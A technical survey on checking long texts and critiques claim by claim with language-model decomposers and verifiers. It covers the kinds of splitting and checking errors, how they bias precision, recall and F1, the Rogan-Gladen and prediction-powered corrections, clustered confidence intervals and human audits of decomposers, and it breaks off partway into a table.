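# Testing language-model decomposers and verifiers against human judgments of single claims

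## How a text is scored claim by claim, and where the scoring can go wrong

Claim-level evaluation scores a long text by the share of its claims that a model labels as supported by evidence. A language model, the decomposer, first splits the text into claims, which are short statements that can each be true or false on their own. The verifier, which is either another model or the same one with a different prompt, then checks each claim against some body of evidence. Researchers first used the method to measure how much of a chatbot's answer was accurate. They now also use it on critiques, which are texts that point out faults in another text, such as a model's answer or a scientific paper. Since models do both steps, anyone who relies on the score needs to know how closely the models' claims and labels match those that careful people would produce.

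Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave the method its standard form in *FActScore*. They reasoned that a long text usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole is close to useless. In their data, even single sentences were often mixed, with about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences containing both supported and unsupported information. A "partly supported" label doesn't help much, because people disagree about what counts as partial, and an all-or-nothing rule gives zero to a text with one error. So they split each text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and reported the percentage that Wikipedia supported. Biographies by three commercial systems of the time scored 42%, 58% and 71%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version.

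Summarization research had used similar small content units since at least 2004, but the automatic version spread quickly. VeriScore is a variant that extracts only the claims a checker could verify, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source reimplementation. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to critiques under the name MetaCritique. In autumn 2026, *Peerify* and *PremiseCheck* applied fact-checking to scientific peer reviews.

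### A worked example

Suppose a user asks who discovered penicillin and when doctors began to use it widely. A model answers that Alexander Fleming discovered it in London in 1938, and that doctors used it widely during the Second World War. The year is wrong (it was 1928) and the rest is right. A critic, human or machine, then writes two sentences:

> The answer gives the wrong year for Fleming's discovery, which was in 1928, and wrongly places it in London. It leaves out Florey and Chain, who turned penicillin into a usable drug.

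A good decomposer would turn this into five claims, which a good verifier would label as follows:

- The answer gives the wrong year for Fleming's discovery of penicillin. (True)
- Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. (True)
- The answer is wrong to place the discovery in London. (False)
- The answer does not mention Florey and Chain. (True)
- Florey and Chain turned penicillin into a usable drug. (True)

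Precision is the share of a text's claims that are correct, here 4/5, or 0.80.

A text scored on precision alone can do well by saying little. Min and colleagues, whose score measures only precision, give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she got back into the line of succession. Catching such omissions requires a second text for comparison. For critiques, this is the reference critique, which the evaluator treats as complete. Suppose the reference critique of the penicillin answer yields four claims: the year is wrong, the right year is 1928, the answer omits Florey and Chain, and the answer omits the American factories that made the wartime supply possible. The verifier checks whether the critic's two sentences state or imply each claim. They cover all but the one about the factories, so recall, the share of the reference's claims that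 the text covers, is 3/4, or 0.75.

F1 combines the two numbers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 for this critique is 0.77. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. A critic who wrote only "the year is wrong" would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40 but an ordinary average of 0.63.

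In this set-up, the decomposer works on two texts. Its errors on the critic's sentences change precision, and errors on the reference critique change recall.

### Errors in the splitting

**Dropped content** is something the text asserts that appears in none of the extracted claims. Dropping the remark about London removes the critique's only mistake and raises precision to 4/4, while dropping the remark about the usable drug instead lowers it to 3/4. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives a real example from a paragraph about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter. VeriScore's decomposer extracted five claims and left out the whole closing sentence, which was about what the aircraft's success depends on. FActScore's decomposer kept that sentence but split it into fragments such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations", from which a checker can't determine what the factor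 affects.

An **invented subclaim** is one that the text does not assert. The decomposer might add that Florey and Chain shared a Nobel Prize with Fleming. This is true, so precision rises to 5/6 because of a claim the critic never made. A false addition would lower it to 4/6. In a medical example from *MedRAGChecker* (2026), an answer on high blood pressure mentioned ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs, and the extracted claims included a preference for them over a rival class in diabetic patients. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) points out that the scoring attributes all such errors to whoever wrote the text, even though the decomposer made them.

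**Lost context** leaves a claim that is faithful to the text but unclear on its own, such as "The year is wrong", extracted from the critique. A verifier given this claim and a reference answer containing "1928" may treat 1928 as the year in question and label the claim false, which lowers precision to 3/5. The problem is not always apparent from the claim itself. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) discusses the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", which reads clearly. But the source sentence was about a podcast on electric vehicles, and a search might turn up Smith opposing regulation in another field. The paper proposes adding the missing context back, checking the claim again, and counting the omission as harmful only if the verdict changes. By that test, a vague phrase like "the court" can be harmless if only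 one court could be meant.

**Changed meaning** is harder to spot because the claim looks like a normal extract. The decomposer might turn the critic's remark about London into "The answer places the discovery in London". That claim is true, so precision becomes 5/5. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes the same problem with an actor's date of birth. The text gives the wrong date, but the decomposer writes the correct one, and the verifier passes the claim.

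Over-splitting adds claims without adding information. If the decomposer splits both claims about Florey and Chain into one per person, there are seven claims, six of them true, and precision rises from 0.80 to 0.86. Nobody has a firm rule for where to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits sensibly into two claims, but that the splitting could continue to "California exists". The annotation guidelines of *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) say that the right granularity is subjective, and tell annotators not to split the date of the Capitol riot into one claim for the year and one for the day. Splitting too little also causes errors. If the critic's first sentence is kept as a single claim, a strict verifier rejects all of it because London is wrong, while a lax one may accept all of it because the year is right. *Distill and Align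 Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports compound claims passing on partial evidence.

Other authors classify the errors differently. Hu and colleagues, for instance, treat invention as a kind of changed meaning. They also found that reducing one kind of error tends to increase another. A prompt that asks for very small claims tends to produce repetition and vagueness, while one that asks for verifiable claims tends to lose detail.

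### Errors in the checking

Now suppose the decomposer produces the five claims correctly. A verifier that is too lenient accepts the false one about London, and precision comes out at 5/5. One plausible cause is word overlap, since "discovery" and "London" both appear in the evidence. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) lists this kind of mistake among the error types it found in a verifier with only one billion parameters. Larger models are lenient too. In *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), a model judge caught 19 of 28 unsupported claims and accepted the other nine.

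A verifier can also be too strict and reject claims that the evidence supports. If the evidence describes how Florey and Chain purified penicillin and tested it on patients, but never uses the words "usable drug", the verifier may reject the claim, and precision falls to 3/5. The model judge in *NewsBench* (2026), which checks claims in AI-written news reports, tended to be too strict. It was much more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it called one false, and it rejected some claims that experts had judged valid.

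A third error comes from having only two labels. Suppose the reference answer covers only Fleming, so the verifier finds no evidence for or against a claim about who turned penicillin into a drug. It will naturally choose "not supported", and the claim then counts the same as a false one. Many systems work this way. Metropolitansky and Larson classed a claim as not supported whenever their searches returned no results. Human annotators can make the same error. Min and colleagues found a case where annotators had rejected the statement that Zamfir Arbore worked on the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms the statement on its page about *Românul*, but not on its page about Arbore.

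Three labels are better than two because they separate claims the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't settle. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) distinguishes "refuted" from "not enough information", and *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes claims that contradict the source paper from "neutral" ones that are absent from it. Comparing verifiers with humans won't reveal that the two kinds have been merged if both sets of labels merge them. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators could answer that they could not tell from the evidence, but the paper counts that answer as unsupported when it calculates agreement, to match the verifiers. High agreement would then show that people and models read the evidence alike, but not how many of the rejected claims are false.

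### Why critiques are harder to split than biographies

Min and colleagues chose biographies because the statements in them are specific and mostly beyond dispute. Their score assumes that whether the source supports a fact is not debatable, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They warn against using it on nuanced or debatable text, which includes many critiques.

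Scoring can go wrong when a critic phrases a claim as a question. The second sentence of the penicillin critique could have been "Why does the answer ignore Florey and Chain, who turned penicillin into a usable drug?" This question presupposes the same two facts that the original sentence states. One existing extractor, Factcheck-GPT, classifies questions as non-claims. That rule would discard the whole sentence and lower precision from 4/5 to 2/3, although only the grammar changed.

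Critiques also contain judgments of importance. "The wrong year is the most serious fault" is arguably the most useful comment on the penicillin answer, but no encyclopedia will settle it. A decomposer can discard such a sentence, which removes much of the point of a critique, or keep it and have the verifier label an opinion true or false. In *Peerify*, 142 of 300 human-verified claims from peer reviews were subjective. Weighting all claims equally is also a problem, because a trivial remark about spelling counts as much as the discovery that the answer is wrong.

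Critics also complain that things are missing. "The answer leaves out Florey and Chain" combines a checkable fact, that the names do not appear, with a judgment that they should. The decomposer can extract one or both. Even the fact is awkward to verify, because no single passage proves an absence and the verifier has to check the whole text. This difficulty is routine in critiques and occasionally arises in biographies too. In a sample of 30 statements that annotators had rejected, Min and colleagues found seven where the error showed only after reading the entire Wikipedia page.

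Critiques are also harder to check because they are about another text as well as the world. To check the claim that an answer gives the wrong year, a verifier needs both the answer and the true date. A critic can know the true date and still misread the answer. *PremiseCheck* has an error type for this in reviews, "misunderstanding", where a comment misreads what the paper does or claims.

### What a validation study can compare

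Researchers who want to know whether to trust such a pipeline can compare it with human judgment at three points.

People can check the extracted claims by reading them beside the original text and looking for anything missing, added or unclear. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the paper's authors did this for 410 claims.

Researchers can give people the claims and the evidence, ideally without the model's verdicts, have them label each claim, and compare their labels with the model's. Or they can compare the final scores, checking whether the pipeline gives a text about the same precision, recall or F1 as people do, or at least ranks several texts in the same order.

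Good agreement at one of these points does not guarantee it at the others, as the penicillin critique shows. If the decomposer drops the false claim about London, the verifier can agree with humans on every remaining claim, but precision will be 1.0 instead of the correct 0.80. If the decomposer lists the claims perfectly but the verifier accepts the London claim and rejects the one about the usable drug, precision will be the correct 0.80 even though two of the five labels are wrong.

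In the original FActScore experiments, Min and colleagues compared a verifier built on ChatGPT with one that combined a smaller LLaMA model and a statistical check. Both used retrieved Wikipedia passages. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones. The LLaMA verifier's mistakes in the two directions roughly cancelled out on two of the three sets of biographies.

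| Biographies written by | Human score | ChatGPT verifier | LLaMA verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 72.3% | 61.6% |

On the PerplexityAI biographies the advantage reversed, and the LLaMA verifier's estimate was ten points too low. Both verifiers still ranked the three systems in the same order as the human annotators did.

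## How splitting and checking errors change precision and recall

Simple algebra shows how a verifier that makes many mistakes, such as the LLaMA verifier in the FActScore experiments, can still produce the right score, and when researchers can correct a wrong one.

### What an imperfect verifier does to a score

Two numbers describe a verifier that only answers yes or no. Sensitivity, or Se, is the share of true claims it accepts. Specificity, or Sp, is the share of false claims it rejects. Let p be the share of the extracted claims that are really true. The verifier accepts a fraction Se of those, plus a fraction 1 − Sp of the false ones, so:

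measured precision = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain p turns this into a straight line:

measured precision = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1)

Statisticians call the slope, Se + Sp − 1, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses. If Se is 0.9 and Sp is 0.8, J is 0.7, so two critics whose true precision differs by 10 points will differ by 7 points in measured precision. The ranking stays the same, provided the verifier makes mistakes at the same rates on both critics' claims.

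Measured and true precision are equal when the true claims it rejects, p × (1 − Se), balance the false claims it accepts, (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). Solving for p gives:

p = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Se) + (1 − Sp))

For this verifier, the errors cancel at a true precision of 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. It overestimates precision for critics below that threshold and underestimates it for those above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same threshold and illustrate it with a more lenient judge (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7), whose errors cancel at 0.75.

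Near the threshold, an accurate overall rate is weak evidence that the individual labels are correct, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits whether the items that chatbots recommend exist in a given catalogue. Its model judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly cancelled, so the 24 mistakes shifted the overall rate by only 4 points.

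Fixed error rates can't explain the FActScore results, though. J is never more than 1, so a verifier with the same Se and Sp on every model's text can't widen the gap between two models' scores. Yet human annotators put the InstructGPT and ChatGPT biographies 15.8 points apart, while both verifiers put them about 17.5 points apart. The LLaMA verifier also shrank the gap between ChatGPT and PerplexityAI from 13.2 points to 2.9. Sampling noise might account for the first discrepancy but probably not for both. More likely, the verifiers' error rates depended on which model wrote the text, which is a problem for several of the corrections below.

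### Adding the decomposer's errors

The p in these formulas is the true share after splitting, which the decomposer may already have changed. If a critique makes 100 claims and 70 are correct, its precision should be 0.70.

- The decomposer drops 10 of the correct claims. Precision is now 60/90, or 0.67.
- It also invents 5 false subclaims, which makes 60/95, or 0.63.
- The verifier (Se 0.9, Sp 0.8) accepts 54 of the 60 true claims and 7 of the 35 false ones. It reports 61/95, or 0.64.

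Splitting causes almost all of the error in the score. The verifier got 13 labels wrong, but its errors nearly cancel at a score of 0.63, so they moved the score by only one point. A perfect verifier would give 0.63, which is slightly further from the true value.

Dropped content changes precision only if the decomposer loses true and false claims at different rates. If it had dropped 7 correct claims and 3 false ones, precision would have stayed at 63/90, or 0.70. Random losses therefore change precision little on average, but systematic losses can distort it, for example when an extractor discards everything phrased as a question and the critic's best points are questions.

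Recall works the same way, except that the decomposer's errors on the reference critique change the denominator. Suppose the reference makes 20 points and the critique covers 10 of them, for a recall of 0.50. If the decomposer misses 4 points that the critique didn't cover, recall rises to 10/16, or 0.625. If it misses 4 covered points instead, recall falls to 6/16, or 0.375. The first case seems more likely, since a subtle or awkwardly worded point is probably harder both for a critic to come up with and for a decomposer to extract.

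The verifier then decides which of the 16 remaining points the critique covers. With the same error rates as before, it accepts 9 of the 10 covered points and, on average, 1.2 of the 6 uncovered ones, so measured recall is 0.64. The critique's true F1 is 0.58 (from precision of 0.70 and recall of 0.50), but its measured F1 is 0.64 because the errors raised measured recall more than they lowered measured precision.

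### Granularity works as a weight

Precision is an average over claims, so a point that the decomposer splits into more pieces counts for more. Suppose a critique makes one true claim and one false one. Precision is 0.5. If the decomposer splits the true claim into four and leaves the false one whole, precision is 4/5, or 0.8, although the critique hasn't changed. In general, if point i yields wᵢ subclaims and a share sᵢ of them are true, then:

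precision = sum of (wᵢ × sᵢ) / sum of wᵢ

The weights wᵢ usually reflect sentence length and the wording of the prompt, and have little to do with how much a point matters.

Splitting everything equally finely doesn't solve this, because a false statement usually has only one wrong detail. If the decomposer also splits the false claim into four, three of the pieces may be true, and the critique then scores 7/8, or 0.88. Finer splitting therefore tends to raise precision even when the decomposer treats every sentence alike, so scores from decomposers with different granularity aren't comparable.

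One remedy is to average within each original point and then across points, so that each point counts once. This estimates a slightly different quantity from an average over all claims. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) likewise treats an average over all units and an average over the groups they come from as separate quantities to estimate.

Researchers who combine results from several texts can pool all the claims or give each text equal weight, and the choice can matter a good deal. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had scientists rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. For each paper's lowest-rated human reviewer, 86.0% of criticisms were correct when all the criticisms were pooled, but 79.1% when every paper counted equally. Reviews with more criticisms evidently had a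 higher share correct. Researchers can report either figure as long as they say which one it is.

### When one false premise sinks the point

Averaging claim scores works better for a list of separate complaints than for an argument. If a critic's case against an answer depends on all six of its premises and one is false, the average is 5/6, or 0.83, even though the case fails. The obvious alternative is to pass a point only if all its premises pass.

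Requiring every premise to pass is closer to how arguments work, but it penalizes critics more for the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent. A sound point with six premises would still score 0.95 on average if we averaged over the premises, but it would fail about a quarter of the time if all six had to pass (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

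The all-or-nothing rule also makes it harder to tell good points from bad. Give the same verifier a specificity of 0.8. A six-premise point with one false premise passes with probability 0.95⁵ × 0.2, or 0.15. For whole points, then, sensitivity is 0.74 and specificity is 0.85, and J falls from 0.75 for single claims to 0.58. For points with k premises, of which at most one is false:

J for whole points = Se^(k − 1) × J for single claims

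So a decomposer that splits more finely inflates scores under averaging and depresses them under the stricter rule.

These figures assume that the verifier's errors are independent. If it tended to reject an argument's premises together, perhaps because its evidence covers none of them, more sound points would pass. In the extreme case, where it rejects all six premises or none, 95% would pass. Real verifiers probably fall between independence and this extreme.

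### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Anyone who knows Se and Sp can run the straight line backwards:

corrected precision = (measured precision + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the worked example, it gives (0.642 − 0.2)/0.7, or 0.63 (60/95), rather than 0.70, because it corrects the verifier's errors but not the decomposer's. The labels used to estimate Se and Sp are on extracted claims. To correct the decomposer's errors, people need to compare those claims with the original text.

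The correction divides by J, so the verifier must be better than guessing. The verifier must also make errors at the same rates on the claims being scored as on the hand-labelled ones. Both true and false claims need enough human labels, because dividing by J magnifies any error in the estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity for one catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

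Kim and colleagues used the correction on a task very close to measuring recall. To find out how often two reviewers of a paper make the same criticism, they had GPT-5.4 read 65,704 pairs of criticisms, each along with the paper, and decide whether the two made the same point about the same part of it. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of 70 matches (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of 94 non-matches (a specificity of 96.8%).

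This judge is good by most standards, but most of the matches it reports can be false when true matches are rare. Suppose that 3% of pairs truly match. Out of 1,000 pairs, the judge finds 26 of the 30 that match, but it also flags about 31 of the 970 that don't. It therefore reports a match rate of 5.7%, nearly double the real one, and more than half of those matches are false.

The real rates turned out to be in this range for pairs that involved a human reviewer:

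| Reviewers compared | Judge's raw rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
| A human and an AI | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the rate for two humans but barely changes it for two AI models, because this judge's errors cancel out when the rate is about 20%.

The interval for two humans extends to zero because the specificity is estimated from just three mistakes in 94 pairs. The Wilson interval for the false-match rate is about 1% to 9%, so false matches alone could produce the judge's raw rate of 6.0%. This doesn't undermine the finding that AI reviewers repeat each other much more than humans do, but it leaves the exact amount of agreement between humans uncertain.

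The correction assumes that the judge's error rates on the hand-labelled pairs also apply to pairs of two human criticisms. Kim and colleagues call this plausible but untested, since the hand-labelled set contained no such pairs. The assumption may not hold, because the hand-labelled set had a larger share of hard cases, where two criticisms address the same part of the paper but make different points. Hard cases were 27 of the 94 hand-labelled non-matches (29%), but Kim and colleagues estimate that they make up only about 9% of non-matching pairs from two human reviewers. If the judge makes most of its false matches on hard cases, its specificity on human pairs is higher than 96.8%, and the corrected 3.4% is too low.

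In calculating recall, a reference point counts as covered if anything in the critique matches it. The human reviews in this study averaged about nine criticisms. At a false-match rate of 3.2% per pair, a reference point with no real counterpart would falsely match at least one of nine criticisms about 25% of the time if the errors were independent. Error rates measured on pairs therefore can't be used directly in the formula for recall. It would be safer to measure how often the final decision about whether a point is covered is wrong.

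### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity at all. People label a random sample of the claims, and the researcher uses the average disagreement in that sample to shift the model's score on the rest:

PPI estimate = model's score on the unlabelled claims + average of (human label − model label) on the labelled ones

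Suppose the verifier accepts 64% of 900 unlabelled claims. In a random sample of 100 other claims, it accepts 65 and people accept 63. Subtracting this difference of 2 percentage points from 64% gives an estimate that people would accept 62% of claims. A bad verifier makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the model:

PPI++ estimate = human score on the labelled claims + λ × (model's score on the unlabelled claims − model's score on the labelled ones)

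Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone. The method picks the λ that minimizes variance, so in large samples its variance is no higher than that of the human-only estimate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods for yes-or-no labels. They proved that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The verifier from the worked example gives a sense of the sizes involved. With 1,000 extracted claims, 100 of them labelled by people, the standard variance formulas give these margins of error:

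| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±9.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.5 points |
| PPI | ±7.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±7.0 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than not using the verifier at all. Lee and colleagues, who recommend the correction, found something similar in real data when they tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. For all seven, the corrected score had at least as large a variance as an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected score to have a smaller variance than the human labels alone.

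Their case for Rogan-Gladen is that it still works when the labelled claims are not a random sample. It uses the judge's separate error rates for true and false claims, which can stay the same when the share of true claims changes. PPI uses the average error, which shifts with that share. In the hand-labelled set for the GPT-5.4 similarity judge, 43% of pairs matched, and the judge missed more matches than it wrongly reported, giving 64 where there were 70. PPI would therefore add 3.7 points to every rate. For two human reviewers, it would raise the rate from 6.0% to 9.7%, when the true rate is probably below 6.0%. Rogan-Gladen was the right choice for this hand-picked set.

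For claim-level scoring, a random sample is usually easy to draw, since the claims are sitting in a spreadsheet, so PPI++ is the better default. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives practical advice based on simulations. The useful measure of a judge is ρ², the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. With N claims in total, n human labels are then worth:

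effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

In the example, ρ² is about 0.5, so 100 human labels combined with the verifier's judgments give as precise an estimate as 181 human labels alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human labels for each system compared, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. The claims used for the correction should not also be used to adjust the verifier's prompt, because the verifier will then look better on those claims than on the rest.

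The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with humans. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, a judge had a kappa of 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect" agreement. Tests on its raw scores still found a difference between identical systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Kappa measures how often the judge errs, not whether its errors favour one system and so bias the comparison.

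A ranking can reverse when the verifier's error rates differ between critics. Suppose critic A has a true precision of 0.70 and critic B 0.65, but B's false claims are more persuasive, so the verifier's specificity is 0.8 on A and only 0.6 on B. If sensitivity is 0.9 for both, A's measured precision is 0.69 and B's is 0.73. Correcting both critics with error rates measured on A alone would widen the reversed gap by a factor of 1/J.

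Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++, using separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and weakening the conclusion when J is low or differs between systems. This doesn't catch every error, because on mathematics questions J did not clearly differ between the two models, yet the shared correction still estimated a gap where there was practically none.

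### Why intervals must resample whole texts

All the margins above assume that claims are independent, but claims from the same text are not. A critic who misreads a paper's method will make several false claims about it. A verifier whose evidence lacks a page will reject every claim that depends on that page. Splitting strengthens this dependence because the pieces of one sentence tend to be right or wrong together. Cutting each claim in two would double the sample size without adding any information.

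Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each text contributes m claims and the correlation between claims from the same text is c, the variance grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × c

Suppose people label 10 claims from each of 10 critiques, and the correlation within a critique, c, is 0.2. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 100 labels give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The margin of error for human labels alone grows from ±9.5 points to about ±16. Labelling one claim from each of 100 critiques would keep the margin at ±9.5 points but require more reading.

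Broska and Howes tested how badly PPI++ performs when researchers ignore this dependence. They used face-recognition software as the verifier to estimate the prime minister's share of screen time in Japanese television news. Each broadcast supplied many near-identical frames. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so in only 25% to 54% of runs. Their corrected version, which allows for dependence within a broadcast, reached 93% to 95% in all but one setting, where people had labelled very few broadcasts. When people labelled 5% of frames, concentrating the labels in whole broadcasts nearly doubled the error compared with spreading them out. Video frames are probably more alike than claims in a critique (the correlation within broadcasts was 0.71), so the effects on claim-level scoring should be smaller, though in the same direction.

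Intervals for F1 also need to account for grouping in the data. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives such intervals for F1 and similar measures. Methods that ignored the grouping substantially understated the uncertainty, and in a real dataset, accounting for it changed the conclusion about whether one system was better than another.

For most evaluations, the simplest solution is to bootstrap over whole critiques. The researcher draws critiques at random with replacement, keeping all the claims, labels and reference points that belong to each, and recomputes precision, recall and F1. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each metric form its 95% confidence interval. To compare two critics on the same answers, the researcher draws answers instead and keeps both critiques of each answer together.

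Kim and colleagues followed this approach. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 82 papers with replacement, pooled the pairs from those papers, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty from the small hand-labelled set, and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. Most of the width of the resulting intervals comes from uncertainty in the judge's error rates, since redrawing the sensitivity and specificity alone gives about ±4 points. Resampling the 65,704 pairs individually would therefore have narrowed the intervals only slightly, but it would have treated pairs that share a criticism as independent. The intervals may still be slightly too narrow, because Kim and colleagues drew the sensitivity and specificity as if the 164 hand-labelled pairs were independent, although those pairs came from only 32 papers.

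## Human audits of the decomposer: dropped, invented and unclear claims

The statistical corrections do not fix the decomposer's errors, so someone has to find them by comparing the claims with the original text. A few research teams have done this, mostly to check a tool they needed for other work, and their results differ considerably.

### Two audits with different results

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a February 2026 comparison of ways to spot errors in long answers, reports the most reassuring figures. Two of its authors read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers, three each about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They checked whether each claim was faithful to the answer and could be understood without the surrounding text, and whether the extraction had left anything out.

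- 409 of the 410 claims were faithful (99.8%).
- 397 were self-contained (96.8%).
- 3 claims were missing.

Unclear claims were the most common error, with 13 cases. Some may be harmless, but the two authors didn't check whether restoring the context would change the verdict. The three missing claims would hardly change a score. If 72% of the 410 claims were true and all three missing ones were false, including them would lower precision by about half a percentage point.

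The paper gives no agreement figure for the two readers. Blinding them to the method wasn't an issue, since there was only one decomposer.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports a stricter audit. It compares a small Llama model (8 billion parameters), trained for the paper to split sentences, with FActScore's decomposer, VeriScore's, and a prompted Llama model about fifty times larger. The audit covered 429 sentences from 25 responses. Three co-authors independently answered five yes-or-no questions without knowing which method had produced the subclaims, and the majority answer was used. The agreement figures include Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

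| Criterion | Question | All three agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Do the subclaims capture every verifiable fact in the sentence? | 80.8% | 0.5 |
| Uniqueness | Does each subclaim add a new fact? | 92.9% | 0.9 |
| Verifiability | Could someone check the subclaim against a reliable source? | 81.9% | 0.7 |
| Coherence | Does the subclaim keep the sentence's meaning, including causal and similar relations? | 73.6% | 0.5 |
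| Clarity | Is the subclaim clear on its own, and not trivial? | 81.2% | 0.7 |

The trained model scored well on all five criteria and beat the larger Llama on most of them. The FActScore and VeriScore decomposers matched it on completeness. But the FActScore decomposer scored close to zero on uniqueness, meaning almost every sentence yielded at least one repeated fact. It also produced trivia such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". In the paper's wider tests it averaged 23 subclaims per text, against about eight for the VeriScore decomposer and the trained model, evidently without covering more of the content.

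The blinding was probably imperfect. An expert who has seen FActScore's output before could recognise it by its length and its fragments.

The agreement figures also give a rough estimate of how often the annotators found something missing. If all three agreed on completeness 80.8% of the time, any two of them agreed about 87% of the time, because one pair out of three still agrees when the vote is split. For kappa to be 0.5, chance agreement must have been about 74%, which happens when annotators answer "complete" about 85% of the time. So they seem to have judged roughly 15% of sentences incomplete across the four methods. The same calculation for coherence suggests that 20% to 27% of the judgments were unfavourable, although FActScore's decomposer affects that figure most because it produces the most subclaims.

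These rates look far worse than three missing claims in 410, partly because they are per sentence rather than per claim. Answers in the uncertainty study averaged about five claims per sentence, so the 410 claims came from roughly 80 sentences. Three missing claims would make at most three of those sentences incomplete, or about 4%. The remaining gap between 4% and 15% could come from weaker decomposers, harder texts or stricter readers, but the two audits aren't enough to separate these explanations.

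### Why dropped content is hard to count

To check for invented claims, an annotator looks for each listed claim in the text. Dropped content is harder to check because the annotator has to work out everything the text asserts, in effect decomposing it again, and then compare the result with the model's list. The annotator can easily miss the same subordinate clause that the model missed.

Annotators also have no agreed full list of the claims in a text. Suppose a decomposer drops the second sentence of the penicillin critique, which is about Florey and Chain. One annotator would count two missing claims, another would count four (one for each person in each claim), and a third might add the implied judgment that the answer should have mentioned the two men.

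Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. Tran, Mai and Le (2026) discuss the sentence "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" in *CREDENCE*, a system for checking and repairing decompositions. Their prompt tells the decomposer to split such a sentence into two statements, one about the crash and one about the website. This loses the word "because", but their measures accept the result. Under the guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, losing a causal relation is a coherence error, though someone else could reasonably call it dropped content.

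The standard for what counts as a single fact also varies. *FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for checking complex claims piece by piece, does not treat a claim as atomic if it gives both the date and the place of an organisation's founding. On its three-point scale for atomicity, subclaims by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 averaged only about 1.8. Tran and colleagues instead treat a claim as compound if it has a second clause, and by that test only 3% to 7% of the claims that four models extracted from Wikipedia sentences were compound. An annotator using the *FactLens* standard would expect more claims, and so could find more of them missing.

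The human studies handle the problem in four ways:

| Study | What annotators do | Unit | Drawback |
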